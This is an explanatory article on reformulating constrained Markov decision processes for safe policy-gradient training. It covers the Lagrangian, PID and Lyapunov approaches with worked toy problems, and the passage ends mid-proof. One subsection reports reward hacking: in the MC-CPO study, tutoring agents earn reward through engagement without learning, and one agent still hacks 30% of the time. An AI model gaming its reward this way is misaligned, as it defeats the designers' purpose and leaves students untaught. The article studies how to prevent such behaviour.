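# Reformulating constrained Markov decision processes for safe policy-gradient training

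## The constrained problem, policy gradients, and what "safe during training" can mean

A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) is a mathematical model of repeated decisions in which a decision-maker tries to maximize reward while keeping a separate measure of cost or harm under a limit. In reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error, the CMDP has become the standard way to express a safety requirement. For instance, a warehouse robot might earn reward for each parcel it delivers and incur a cost for each collision, and its operator might set a limit on the average collision cost.

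Many methods for training neural networks to act are policy-gradient methods, which repeatedly estimate what small change in the agent's behaviour would raise its expected reward and then make that change. In their basic form, these methods cannot impose a limit on cost, so researchers reformulate the constrained problem into one they can handle. They may subtract a penalty for each unit of cost (set by a Lagrange multiplier), replace the single long-run limit with a limit at every state (using a Lyapunov function), or add a barrier term that makes the objective fall steeply as the cost nears its limit.

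### The constrained problem

At each time step t of an ordinary Markov decision process (MDP), the agent observes a state sₜ, takes an action aₜ and receives a reward r(sₜ, aₜ). The environment then moves to a new state, with probabilities that depend only on the current state and action. The agent chooses actions using its policy π, where π(a|s) is the probability of taking action a in state s. Training adjusts the policy's parameters θ, which for a neural network are its weights. A trajectory is the sequence of states and actions in one run.

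Rewards further in the future count for less. A discount factor γ, at least 0 and below 1, multiplies a reward t steps ahead by γᵗ, so with γ = 0.9 a reward ten steps away counts for about a third of its face value. The expected discounted reward of a policy is

J(π) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ) ],

where E stands for the average over all the trajectories that the policy might produce. A CMDP adds a second number at each step, the constraint cost d(sₜ, aₜ), and adds it up in the same way:

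D(π) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ d(sₜ, aₜ) ].

The problem is then to maximise J(π) subject to D(π) ≤ d0, where d0 is the cost limit. A policy that meets the limit is called feasible. A CMDP can have several costs, each with its own limit, but one is enough to show most of the important points.

The usual reference for the model is Eitan Altman's 1999 book *Constrained Markov Decision Processes*. Its publisher, Routledge, describes the subject as a single controller with several objectives, such as short delays and high throughput, and the book's worked cases include a single-server queue. The definition has changed little since. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) starts from Altman's model, using reward to measure task performance and cost to measure safety. *Conditional Sequence Modeling for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses an undiscounted version with a fixed number of steps, and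 also calls a policy feasible when its expected total cost is within the limit.

Linear programming finds the best feasible policy when there are few states and actions and the transition probabilities are known. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017) notes that no comparable method existed for high-dimensional control, such as a simulated robot with many joints. *Safe Policy Learning for Continuous Control* (Chow, Nachum and colleagues) cites Altman's result that if any feasible policy exists, some optimal policy depends only on the current state. The search can therefore be limited to policies of this kind.

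A very small problem makes the definitions concrete. It has one state and an action a between 0 and 1, which one can think of as speed. Each step earns a reward of a and incurs a cost of a², with γ = 0.9 and d0 = 2.5. Since 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10, a policy that always takes action a has

J = 10a and D = 10a².

The limit requires a² ≤ 0.25, so the best feasible action is a = 0.5, with J = 5 and D = 2.5. Randomizing the action does not help, because the average of the squares is always at least the square of the average. Without the limit, the best action would be a = 1, which doubles J and quadruples D. Each reformulation can be applied to this problem, and because the answer is known, it is easy to compare how the methods reach 0.5 and how far they stray on the way.

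### Why keep the cost apart from the reward?

A designer could instead subtract a fixed penalty for harm from the reward and train on the result. Ray, Achiam and Amodei, in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, give two reasons against this. First, there is no formula, checkable before training, that converts a required level of safety into the right penalty. If the penalty is too small, the agent learns unsafe behaviour, and if it is too large, the agent may learn nothing. Second, even a penalty that eventually leads to safe behaviour does not ensure safe behaviour during training.

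OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), which announced the test environments released with that paper, illustrates the first point with a self-driving car that earns money for each trip and pays a fine for each collision. If the pay is high enough, the car does best by driving recklessly and paying the fines. Under a constraint, the designer chooses an acceptable collision rate, and training adjusts the fine until the car meets it. Safety requirements also tend to have a point past which reducing cost further brings no benefit. A limit expresses this directly, while a fixed penalty keeps rewarding the agent for more caution beyond that point.

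The opposing view is Rich Sutton's reward hypothesis, that a single reward can capture any goal. The blog post *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020) tests a narrow reading of it on a problem with two states, left and right. From the left state, the agent can stay, with reward 0 and cost 0, or move right, with reward 1 and cost 1. In the right state it can only stay, with reward 1 and cost −1. The discount factor γ is 0, so only immediate rewards and costs count, and the limit on expected cost is 0.

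Suppose the agent starts on the left with probability 3/4. If it always moves right, its expected cost is 0.5, which breaks the limit. If it always stays, it earns only 0.25. The best policy moves right with probability 1/3, earning 0.5 at an expected cost of exactly 0. An MDP with a single reward always has a deterministic optimal policy, so whatever fixed weights the designer uses to merge reward and cost, an algorithm that solves the merged problem may return one of the two deterministic policies. Here one is unsafe and the other earns half as much as the best policy. The best probability of moving right also depends on the probability of starting on the left, whereas in an ordinary MDP one policy can be optimal for every starting point.

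This does not settle whether constraints make an agent safe, because someone still has to write the cost function. Critics object that constraints therefore only move the problem of specifying what people want from the reward function to the cost function. Ray and colleagues reply that designers can learn cost functions from human data just as they learn reward functions, and conjecture that a rule such as "do not hit people" will transfer between tasks better than a reward for assembling a particular product. The conjecture is reasonable, but OpenAI still listed safe transfer between tasks as an open problem when it released the environments.

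### Value functions and the policy gradient

Policy-gradient methods rely on three functions that describe how good things look from a given state. The value function V(s) is the expected discounted reward from state s onward under the current policy. The Q-function Q(s, a) is the same quantity when the agent first takes action a and only then follows the policy. The two fit together through the Bellman equation,

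Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ E[ V(s′) ],

where s′ is the next state. The advantage A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s) measures how much better action a is than what the policy does on average in that state. With the constraint cost in place of the reward, the same definitions give V_D, Q_D and A_D, where a positive advantage means that an action is more harmful than usual.

In the one-state problem, a policy that always plays 0.3 has value V = 3, so Q(a) = a + 0.9 × 3 = a + 2.7, and the advantage is a − 0.3. Its cost value is V_D = 0.9, and the cost advantage is a² − 0.09. Switching to any action above 0.3 increases both reward and cost.

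Sutton, McAllester and colleagues (2000), in *Policy Gradient Methods for Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation*, proved the theorem that turns these functions into a training method. For a policy π_θ with parameters θ,

∇J(θ) = Σₛ ρ(s) Σₐ ∇π_θ(a|s) Q(s, a),

where ∇ is the gradient with respect to θ and ρ(s) is the discounted number of times that the policy is expected to visit state s. The proof starts from the fact that V(s) is the average of Q(s, a) over the policy's actions. Differentiating this average gives one term for the change in the action probabilities and one for the change in Q. Rewards and transition probabilities do not depend on θ, so Q changes only through the value of the next state. The gradient at one state is therefore a local term plus γ times the expected gradient at the next state. Substituting this expression into itself again and again leaves a sum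 of local terms, each weighted by how often the policy reaches the state.

A change in the policy also changes which states the agent visits, and that effect depends on an environment the agent does not know. The theorem is useful because no derivative of the visit frequencies appears in it. An algorithm can run the policy, record what happens, and average

∇ log π_θ(aₜ|sₜ) Âₜ

over the recorded steps, where Âₜ is an estimate of the advantage. (Strictly, the discounted form of the theorem also weights later steps by γᵗ, which most implementations ignore.) Using the advantage in place of Q leaves the expected gradient unchanged, because the action probabilities in each state always sum to 1 and anything that depends only on the state cancels out. It can make the estimate much less noisy. In practice a second neural network, the critic, usually supplies the value estimates.

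The theorem also applies to D, with Q_D in place of Q, so the gradient of the cost is as easy to write down as the gradient of the reward. But the theorem doesn't give a rule for using the two together. In the one-state problem, the reward gradient is 10 and the cost gradient is 20a. An algorithm that follows only the reward gradient will increase a from 0.3 past 0.5 and stop at 1, where the cost is four times the limit.

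### TRPO, PPO and DDPG

Much of the work on constraints builds on three policy-gradient methods. Two of them mainly control the step size, because a gradient is reliable only near the current policy and too large a step can ruin a neural network's behaviour.

*Trust Region Policy Optimization* (Schulman, Levine and colleagues, 2015) introduces TRPO. It starts from an exact identity in which the gain in J from a new policy equals the sum of the old policy's discounted advantages along the new policy's trajectories. Those trajectories are not available in advance, so the algorithm uses the states that the old policy visits. This surrogate objective has the right gradient at the current policy. Elsewhere, its error is at most C times the largest Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another, between the old and new policies at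 any state. Here C = 4εγ/(1 − γ)², and ε is the largest absolute advantage.

With γ = 0.9 this already comes to 360ε, and a penalty that large would allow only tiny steps. TRPO therefore maximises the surrogate while keeping the average KL divergence below a chosen δ. This constraint limits how much the policy changes in one update and is unrelated to harm. In the one-state problem it would slow the climb from 0.3 to 1 without stopping it at 0.5.

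Proximal policy optimization (PPO), from Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, gets a similar effect more cheaply. It looks at the ratio w between the new and old probability of each recorded action and maximises the average of

min( w Â, clip(w, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) Â ),

where ε is now a small number such as 0.2 and "clip" cuts off any value outside the range. Once a good action has become 20% more likely, the objective offers no further gain for making it more likely still. This lets PPO make several passes over the same batch of data. On seven simulated robot tasks, clipping at 0.2 gave an average normalised score of 0.82. The best version with a KL penalty scored 0.74, and the version with neither scored −0.39, which is worse than random behaviour.

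TRPO and PPO are still used well beyond robotics. *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* (2026) starts from PPO, and *Group Adaptive Clipping Policy Optimization* (2026) builds on TRPO's bound for training in which an automatic check scores each output. TRPO and PPO are on-policy, which means each update needs fresh data from the policy being updated.

Deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG), introduced in *Continuous control with deep reinforcement learning* (Lillicrap, Hunt and colleagues, 2015), trains a policy network, the actor, to output a single action for each state instead of a probability distribution. A critic learns Q from the Bellman equation, and each update shifts the actor's output in the direction that increases the critic's estimate. Slowly changing copies of both networks supply the critic's training targets, which makes learning much more stable.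 DDPG is off-policy, meaning the critic can learn from data that older policies produced. It stores this data in a replay buffer and reuses it, so each update needs less new interaction with the environment. To explore, DDPG adds random noise to the actor's actions during training.

TRPO, PPO and DDPG cannot enforce D ≤ d0 without modification. TRPO and PPO maximise reward advantages and DDPG maximises a reward critic, so the constraint cost does not appear in any of their objectives. Training a second critic for the cost is easy, but using it to enforce a limit is harder. Ideally, as Achiam and colleagues describe, each update would consider all policies close to the current one and pick the policy with the highest J that satisfies the limit. The algorithm would then have to evaluate D for policies that have never run, using data from a different policy, and such off-policy evaluation is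 notoriously difficult.

Checking a limit also requires a more accurate critic than estimating a gradient does. Sutton and colleagues note that their method only needs the critic to get the relative values of actions right in each state. But whether D is below 2.5 depends on its absolute level, which a critic can get wrong even when those relative values are right.

Ray and colleagues tested how such methods behave when they are trained without regard to cost. In 18 simulated environments, robots had to reach goals, press buttons or push boxes while avoiding hazards and other obstacles. With results scaled so that ordinary PPO had a return of 1 and a constraint violation of 1, TRPO had a return of 1.09 and a violation of 1.13. Adding an adaptive penalty on cost to PPO reduced the violation to 0.026, but it also reduced the return to 0.24. Some of that loss may come from the difficulty of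 training with a penalty, but there was clearly a trade-off between reward and safety in these tasks.

### Four meanings of "safe"

Calling a training method safe can mean at least four things. Suppose training produces policies π₁, π₂, and so on, each of which acts in the environment for a while before the next update. For each condition, the last column of the table gives a case from the one-state problem that meets it.

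| What is safe | Condition | A case that meets it |
|---|---|---|
| The final policy | D ≤ d0 for the last policy | Training spends most of its time at a = 1 and ends at a = 0.5 |
| The average over training | The mean of D(πₖ) over all training policies is at most d0 | A quarter of the policies play a = 1 and the rest play a = 0 |
| Every training policy | D(πₖ) ≤ d0 for every k | Every policy plays a = 1 with probability 1/4 at each step, and otherwise a = 0 |
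| Every trajectory | The discounted cost of each single run is at most d0, with probability 1 | Every policy always plays a ≤ 0.5 |

When all the training happens in a simulator, where collisions hurt nobody, only the final policy needs to be safe. According to Chow and colleagues, the standard Lagrangian method produces a safe policy once training has converged, but it doesn't guarantee that the policies before that are safe.

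The average matters when the agent learns in the real world and the concern is total harm. Ray and colleagues recommend a measure of this kind, the cost rate, which is the total cost during training divided by the number of steps. Its main weakness, which they acknowledge, is that a run whose cost swings wildly can have the same rate as a steady one. A long run can also dilute serious harm near the start. A good average also does not imply a safe final policy, since the quarter of policies in the table that play a = 1 could come last.

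In its full sense, "safety during training" means that every policy during training is feasible, which implies both of the weaker conditions. Achiam and colleagues and Chow and colleagues state this as their aim, though they promise only "near" satisfaction of the constraint in their abstracts. Training must start from a feasible policy to meet this condition, because no update rule can change whether the first policy was safe.

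Whether the constraint is satisfied also depends on which policy one checks. If DDPG has learned exactly a = 0.5 and explores by adding noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, the expected cost of the actions it takes is 10 × (0.25 + 0.01) = 2.6, which violates the constraint even though the learned policy satisfies it.

All three conditions concern expected cost, which averages over trajectories. The policy in the third row of the table has an expected cost of exactly 2.5, but the cost of a single run has a standard deviation of about 1, so many runs exceed the limit. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) treats keeping every trajectory within the limit as a separate and stricter problem, and *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) extends that requirement to training. This is closer to what control engineers usually mean by safety, which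 is that the system must always satisfy hard constraints. Chow and colleagues state explicitly that the CMDP notion is different.

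## The Lagrangian view: put a price on violations

The simplest way to train under a constraint aims only for a final policy that satisfies it, which is enough when all the training takes place in a simulator. The agent is trained on the reward r − λd, where d is the constraint cost and λ is the penalty per unit of that cost, and λ is raised for as long as the policy exceeds the limit. For any given λ, this is an ordinary problem with a single reward, so PPO, TRPO or any other standard method can train the agent. The designer only has to add λ and a rule for updating it.

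Supporters can also point to results in the Safety Gym environments, where simple Lagrangian algorithms matched or outperformed constrained policy optimization, a method designed to satisfy the constraint during training. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020) note in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* that such methods tend to be more complex.

### From a limit to a price

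The Lagrangian combines the reward, the cost and the limit in one expression:

L(θ, λ) = J(θ) − λ(D(θ) − d0), with λ ≥ 0.

Suppose an adversary sees the policy and then picks λ to minimise L. If the policy exceeds the limit, the adversary can push L to minus infinity by raising λ. If the policy is feasible, the adversary can do no better than λ = 0, which leaves L = J. Maximising L against this adversary is therefore the same as solving the original constrained problem.

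The Lagrangian method reverses the order and solves

min over λ ≥ 0 of max over θ of [ J(θ) − λ(D(θ) − d0) ].

This is the dual problem. For a fixed λ, the inner maximisation is ordinary reinforcement learning. Its value is an upper bound on the reward of any feasible policy, because D − d0 is at most zero for such a policy and so L is at least J. The outer minimisation finds the lowest such bound. A solution to both versions of the problem is a saddle point, a pair (θ*, λ*) at which no change in θ raises L and no change in λ lowers it.

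A learning algorithm moves towards such a point by alternating two updates:

θ ← θ + η_θ (∇J(θ) − λ∇D(θ))

λ ← max(0, λ + η_λ (D(θ) − d0)).

The policy climbs the gradient of the penalised reward. The price rises after a violation, falls when there is slack, and never becomes negative.

Convergence proofs usually require the price to change more slowly than the policy. *Reward Constrained Policy Optimization* (Tessler, Mankowitz and Mannor, 2018) assumes that both step sizes shrink over time, that each sums to infinity while its squares have a finite sum, and that the ratio η_λ/η_θ goes to zero, which gives the policy time to adapt to each price as if it were constant. The proof also assumes that every local minimum of the constraint cost is feasible. At a very high price the agent does almost nothing except reduce this cost, so if it could get stuck at an infeasible minimum, no price would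 get it out. Under these assumptions and standard conditions on stability and noise, the updates converge with probability 1 to a feasible policy, though it may be only locally optimal.

In the one-state problem from the previous section, L = 10a − λ(10a² − 2.5). The best action for a given λ is a = 1/(2λ), or a = 1 if λ is 0.5 or less. The following run starts at λ = 0.5, uses a dual step η_λ of 0.05, and finds the best action before each update to λ.

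| Price λ | Action a | Reward J | Cost D (limit 2.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.875 | 0.571 | 5.71 | 3.27 |
| 0.913 | 0.547 | 5.47 | 3.00 |
| 0.938 | 0.533 | 5.33 | 2.84 |
| 1 (in the limit) | 0.5 | 5 | 2.5 |

The method converges to the right policy, but every policy along the way exceeds the limit. Starting at λ = 2 would avoid this, because the first action would be 0.25 and the cost would approach 2.5 from below. But in a real problem, nobody knows in advance how high λ must start, and a larger dual step can undo the benefit. With a step of 0.3, λ falls from 2 to 0.98 in three updates, and the policy then exceeds the limit.

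### A learned price on simulated robots

Tessler and colleagues turned these updates into a practical algorithm, reward constrained policy optimization (RCPO). A critic learns the value of the penalised reward r − λd, the policy is trained on the critic's estimates, and the multiplier λ changes more slowly than either. The multiplier update uses the measured value of the constraint, so the limit can apply to quantities that are not discounted sums, such as an average or the probability of a crash.

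"Reward Constrained Policy Optimization" tests RCPO with PPO on six simulated robots, limiting average motor torque to 25% to prolong the motors' life. The multiplier started at 0 and had a learning rate of 0.0000005, while the policy network's was 0.0003. The paper also compares RCPO with training under several fixed multipliers. Each table cell gives the final torque, then the reward.

| Robot | λ = 0 | λ = 0.1 | λ = 100 | Learned λ |
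|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swimmer | 30.4%, 94 | 32.8%, 17 | 2.4%, 12 | 24.0%, 73 |
| Walker2d | 24.6%, 3,364 | 13.6%, 824 | 17.8%, 266 | 25.2%, 592 |
| Hopper | 31.5%, 2,611 | 15.7%, 866 | 14.3%, 329 | 26.0%, 1,139 |
| Humanoid | 28.6%, 617 | 28.5%, 1,152 | 30.5%, 119 | 24.3%, 606 |
| HalfCheetah | 37.8%, 2,990 | 13.9%, −0.4 | 13.9%, −2.4 | 26.7%, 1,547 |
| Ant | 36.7%, 1,313 | 16.6%, 1,012 | 16.7%, 957 | 15.2%, 1,032 |

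No fixed price in the table worked for every robot. A price of 0.1 suited Ant, but it left HalfCheetah with no reward and failed to bring Swimmer under the limit. The learned price brought every robot below the limit except Walker2d, Hopper and HalfCheetah, which ended slightly above it.

RCPO did poorly on Walker2d, where PPO without any penalty met the torque limit and achieved more than five times the reward. The best penalty weight there was apparently zero, and RCPO did not return to it. Tessler and colleagues describe a similar problem with large fixed penalties. Rewards are small early in training, so a heavily penalized agent may learn only to satisfy the constraint and settle into a poor local optimum.

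### Why the duality gap is zero

The dual problem gives an upper bound on the best feasible reward, but the bound is not obviously tight. The difference between the bound and that reward is the duality gap. In the one-state problem, the inner maximum is 2.5/λ + 2.5λ for λ ≥ 0.5. Its lowest value is 5, at λ = 1. The best feasible policy also has a reward of 5, so the gap is zero.

A zero duality gap is a standard result for convex problems, but J and D are not convex or concave functions of the policy. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (Paternain, Chamon and colleagues, 2019) proved that the gap is still zero if rewards and costs are bounded and at least one policy satisfies the constraints with some slack (Slater's condition). The result holds when the agent may choose among all policies.

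The proof describes a policy by how often it does things. Let ρ(s, a) be the discounted number of times that the agent is expected to be in state s and take action a. Then

J = Σ ρ(s, a) r(s, a) and D = Σ ρ(s, a) d(s, a),

and both are linear in ρ. The frequencies also have to be consistent with the environment. For every state s′,

Σₐ ρ(s′, a) = p₀(s′) + γ Σₛ Σₐ P(s′|s, a) ρ(s, a),

where p₀ gives the starting probabilities and P the transition probabilities. In words, the agent is in a state as often as it starts there or arrives from elsewhere. These equations are linear too, and any non-negative ρ that satisfies them corresponds to a policy, which takes action a in state s with probability ρ(s, a)/Σₐ ρ(s, a). (In states that the agent never visits, any choice will do.) The CMDP is therefore a linear program in ρ.

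Averages of achievable frequencies are therefore achievable. If one policy is best for a limit of 2 and another is best for a limit of 4, some third policy has the average of their frequencies, so it meets a limit of 3 and earns the average of their rewards. The best attainable reward is thus a concave function of the limit, and a straight line that touches its graph at d0 lies on or above the graph everywhere. The slope of that line is the optimal price λ*, the rate at which the best reward increases as the limit is relaxed. In the one-state problem, the best reward is √(10·d0), whose slope at d0 = 2.5 is 1.

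A neural network cannot represent every policy, which reintroduces a gap. Suppose that for any policy there is a setting of the network whose action probabilities differ from it by at most ε in total in each state. If rewards and costs never exceed B_r and B_d in size, Paternain and colleagues bound the loss in the value of the dual problem by

(B_r + λ_ε B_d) ε/(1 − γ),

where λ_ε is the optimal price for a slightly tighter limit. For the one-state problem with ε = 0.01, this comes to about 0.2, compared with an optimal reward of 5. But the condition on the network is demanding. As the paper acknowledges, policy networks usually output only the mean, and sometimes the variance, of a distribution over actions. Such a network cannot represent a policy that takes one of two very different actions with equal probability.

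Paternain and colleagues also checked the theory in a small grid world, where an agent had to reach a goal by crossing one of two bridges and avoid the shorter, unsafe one with 99% probability. When they solved the inner problem exactly for each value of the Lagrange multiplier, the gap effectively vanished. When they took a single policy-gradient step instead, it shrank more slowly. Grouping neighbouring cells together, so that the agent had to act the same way in all of them, increased the gap, and with the coarsest grouping the agent could not learn a successful policy.

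The zero duality gap also depends on having a single environment. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) studies agents that must do well under the worst of several possible transition models. It gives an example where the gap is positive but becomes zero once the uncertainty about the model is removed.

### When no fixed price gives the right policy

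Even with a zero gap and exactly the right price, an algorithm can return the wrong policy, as in the two-state problem of the previous section. For a simpler case, consider one state and two actions, one with reward 1 and cost 1 and the other with neither. With γ = 0.9, the largest possible cost is 10, and the limit is half of that. If the agent takes the costly action with probability x, then J = 10x and D = 10x, so the best feasible policy has x = 0.5 and earns 5. The Lagrangian is

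L = 10x(1 − λ) + 5λ.

For any price below 1, the best choice is x = 1, which costs twice the limit. For any price above 1, it is x = 0, which earns nothing. At λ = 1, every x gives L = 5. This equals the best feasible reward, so the duality gap is zero, but the agent can't determine which x to choose from the optimal price alone.

Csaba Szepesvári's blog post *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* calls the belief that the right price is enough the "scalarization fallacy" and explains it with rock-paper-scissors. Against an opponent who plays all three moves at random, every strategy has the same expected winnings. Only the random strategy is safe, though, because the opponent could exploit any other by changing their own play. In the same way, x = 0.5 is the only choice at λ = 1 that gives the price no reason to move. (The post takes this as evidence that the reward hypothesis is too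 narrow. Bowling, Martin and colleagues, in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, set out to specify exactly which requirements on goals would make the hypothesis true.)

*State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) gives a more concrete example. A robot must spend at least a third of its time in each of two regions and otherwise as much time as possible at a base between them. From the base it has to go to one of the regions, and from a region it can stay or return to base. Choosing between the available moves with equal probability is optimal. If the designer instead gives each region a fixed weight, the robot either returns to base too often or stays in one region forever. The only exception is when both weights are exactly 1, and then every policy is equally good. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues expect such cases to be widespread, since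 the best policy in a CMDP often has to randomise.

Their remedy is to treat the multiplier as part of the state. During training, the agent learns a policy π(a|s, λ) that maximises the penalised reward for many different values of λ. After training, the multiplier keeps changing with the costs the agent incurs, so it tracks how far the agent is over or under its budget. In the two-action problem, suppose the limit is now an average cost of 0.5 per step, and λ is updated after each step with a dual step size of 0.1. At λ = 0.98 the agent takes the costly action, which raises λ to 1.03. It then takes the free action, which returns λ to 0.98. By alternating between the two, the agent incurs exactly the permitted average cost, although neither of the policies it switches between is optimal.

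Calvo-Fullana and colleagues prove that the long-run average cost of a trajectory produced this way meets the limit with probability 1. The long-run average reward is within η_λB²/2 of the optimum, where B bounds how far the cost of one step can be from the limit. They tested the method on a robot that had to spend at least 20%, 15%, 10% and 5% of its time in four regions, and all 100 test runs of 200,000 steps met the requirements.

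However, the guarantee is about long-run averages and does little to limit costs early in a run. If λ starts at 0 in the two-action problem, the agent takes the costly action about 20 times in a row. The discounted cost of those steps alone is 8.8, well above the discounted limit of 5.

Averaging all the policies from training can also recover the right mixture, but with neural networks this generally means storing every set of weights. Keeping only the latest policy is not safe in these problems, because it may be at either extreme.

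This casts some doubt on the advice to update the Lagrange multiplier slowly. Szepesvári simulated a two-action problem of this kind and found that only the variable with the slower updates converged. When the multiplier was the slower one, the policy kept switching between its extremes, and he writes that the approach "just cannot work" here. He recommends updating the multiplier quickly and the policy slowly, although he had not seen a complete analysis of that approach.

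The disagreement with Tessler and colleagues is smaller than it seems, because their proof assumes that the policy settles at a definite point for each price and that the price can then follow this point. This assumption holds in the one-state problem with continuous actions, where a = 1/(2λ) changes smoothly. It fails in the two-action problem, where the best policy jumps from x = 1 to x = 0 as the price passes 1, leaving no smoothly changing point to follow. Changing the price slowly therefore looks reasonable when each price has a single best policy that varies smoothly, but not when the best policy has to randomise.

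### Oscillation and PID control

Training can also oscillate in problems where a single value of the multiplier λ does give the right policy. The usual update makes λ a running total of past violations, which control engineers call integral control. Stooke and colleagues attribute the oscillation to this update. After the cost rises above the limit, λ takes time to grow. It peaks as the cost returns to the limit, so it keeps pushing the cost down. The cost and λ then rise and fall a quarter of a cycle apart. When Stooke and colleagues trained a simulated four-legged robot to press buttons under a cost limit of 200, both oscillated throughout training.

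The one-state problem shows what determines this. Suppose that a and λ both follow their gradients continuously, at rates η_θ and η_λ, and let z be the distance of a from 0.5. Near the solution,

z″ + 20η_θ z′ + 100η_θη_λ z = 0,

which is the equation of a spring with friction. The solution oscillates exactly when η_λ is larger than η_θ. A slow multiplier avoids the oscillation, but as Stooke and colleagues point out, it also means that many policies may violate the constraint before the penalty takes full effect. In the two-action problem there is no friction term, because J and D are both linear in x, and the oscillation never dies out at any fixed rates.

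Their solution is PID control, a standard technique in engineering that adds a proportional and a derivative term to the integral one. In outline, the multiplier after update k becomes

λₖ = max(0, K_I Σⱼ(Dⱼ − d0) + K_P(Dₖ − d0) + K_D(Dₖ − Dₖ₋₁)),

where the sum runs over all policies so far and the three K's are constants that the designer chooses. The proportional term responds to a violation immediately, and the derivative term responds to a rising cost before it reaches the limit, although Stooke and colleagues warn that it can cause instability.

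In the one-state problem, the proportional term raises the friction coefficient from 20η_θ to (20 + 100K_P)η_θ. Setting K_P = 0.2 doubles the friction, so the multiplier can move up to four times as fast as the policy without causing oscillation. The two-action problem has no friction without the proportional term. Adding the term makes gradient updates settle at x = 0.5.

Stooke and colleagues found that PID control damped the oscillations on the button task and greatly reduced violations, and they reported the best results in Safety Gym at the time. But *Saute RL* (2022), which proposes a different method, later compared PID control with an ordinary multiplier under TRPO and found no significant difference even after considerable tuning. On a task with a simulated car, the mean cost was 13.7 with PID control, 16.7 with the ordinary multiplier and 19.9 with no constraint. The worst 1% of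 runs had costs of at least 83 with PID control and 64 with the ordinary multiplier. The benefit of PID control probably depends heavily on the task and the choice of constants.

### A multiplier against reward hacking

Reward hacking means earning a high reward in a way that defeats the reward's purpose. For example, a tutoring program that learns to maximise student engagement might give students easy tasks that teach them nothing. *MC-CPO* (Olukola and Rahimi, 2026) combines two safeguards meant to prevent this. It blocks any lesson whose prerequisites the student has not mastered, and it uses Lagrange multipliers to limit unwanted outcomes such as engagement without learning.

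The smallest test of MC-CPO has two actions. Hacking earns a reward of 1 and incurs a cost of 1, while real teaching earns 0.6 and incurs no cost. Each method trained for 20,000 episodes with 10 random seeds. Without a constraint, the agent hacked 99.9% of the time and had an average return of 0.999. With MC-CPO, the multiplier rose during the early violations and then levelled off, the hacking rate fell to 0.04%, and the return was 0.600, the most an agent can earn without hacking. Training without a constraint and filtering out the hacking action afterwards gave a return of only 0.0005, because the trained policy had almost stopped teaching.

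This demonstrates the mechanism clearly, but on an easy problem. The best safe policy is deterministic, so the difficulty with mixing two actions does not arise, and any fixed Lagrange multiplier above 0.4 would make teaching more attractive than hacking.

A longer test had five lessons, each a prerequisite for the next, and five steps per episode. The returns over 10 seeds were 4.768 without a constraint, 3.538 with MC-CPO and 2.941 with the filter. Olukola and Rahimi interpret this as a better trade-off than filtering. However, MC-CPO hacked 30% of the time, and since every teaching action earns the same 0.6, all of its extra return over the filter comes from hacking. In the remaining time, it taught more effectively than the filter, which often repeated lessons the student had already mastered. Its discounted cost for engagement without learning was 2.59, compared with 3.63 for the filter.

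With neural networks, the results were mixed. In a simulated course of 15 concepts, MC-CPO lowered the return from 34.64 to 32.73 and kept all three costs no more than 10% above their limits. In a course of 25 concepts, it kept the costs in that range in 8 of 10 seeds. Olukola and Rahimi then built environments from the records of two real tutoring platforms and set each limit at 90% of the cost without a constraint. With the same 10% tolerance, MC-CPO met all the limits in 2 of 10 seeds on one platform and in none on the other.

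## The Lyapunov view: replace one long-run limit by a limit at every state

In control theory, a Lyapunov function gives each state of a system a number, much like stored energy, that does not increase as the system moves. An engineer who finds one can prove that the system is stable without tracing every path it might take. *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (Kushwaha and Biron, 2025) lists Lyapunov functions among the most common certificates of this kind.

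Chow, Nachum and colleagues (2018), in *A Lyapunov-based Approach to Safe Reinforcement Learning*, applied Lyapunov functions to constraint cost. They derive a limit for each state from a policy known to be feasible. Any policy that respects all of these limits also satisfies the original constraint, so a policy improved within them stays feasible throughout training.

Limits at individual states suit reinforcement learning because many algorithms choose actions one state at a time. Under the constraint D ≤ d0, whether a risky action is allowed in one state depends on the costs the agent incurs in all the others. A simple fix is to divide the budget equally over time. Chow and colleagues describe a version of this, the step-wise surrogate, in which the expected cost of the next step must never exceed d0/T, where T is the maximum number of steps. If a robot may hit five obstacles in 200 steps,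 the limit is 0.025 per step, so the robot can choose to drive over an obstacle with a probability of at most 2.5% at any step. Every policy that meets this limit is feasible, but much of the budget may go unused.

### A function that bounds future cost

The Lyapunov method needs a feasible baseline policy π_B. In this section, V_D, Q_D and A_D are the cost value, cost Q-function and cost advantage of π_B. For any policy π and any function L of the state, define

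T_π[L](s) = Σₐ π(a|s) ( d(s, a) + γ E[ L(s′) ] ).

This is the cost Bellman operator. It takes the expected cost of one step under π and adds the discounted value of L at the next state. A non-negative function L is a Lyapunov function for π_B if

T_{π_B}[L](s) ≤ L(s) at every state s, and L(s₀) ≤ d0,

where s₀ is the start state. (If the start is random, the average of L over the possible starts must be at most d0.) One can think of L(s) as the budget that the agent holds in state s. The first condition means that the budget covers the cost of the next step plus the discounted budget the agent will need afterwards. The second means that the agent does not start with more than the limit.

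At least one such function always exists, namely V_D. It satisfies the first condition with equality, by the Bellman equation for the cost, and the second because π_B is feasible.

Now take any other policy π that satisfies the same inequality, T_π[L](s) ≤ L(s) at every state. The proof that π is feasible has three steps:

1. If one function is nowhere larger than another, this remains true after applying T_π to both, because probabilities and γ are never negative. Applying T_π to both sides of T_π[L] ≤ L therefore gives T_π[T_π[L]] ≤ T_π[L] ≤ L. Repeating this k times shows that the result, T_πᵏ[L], never exceeds L.
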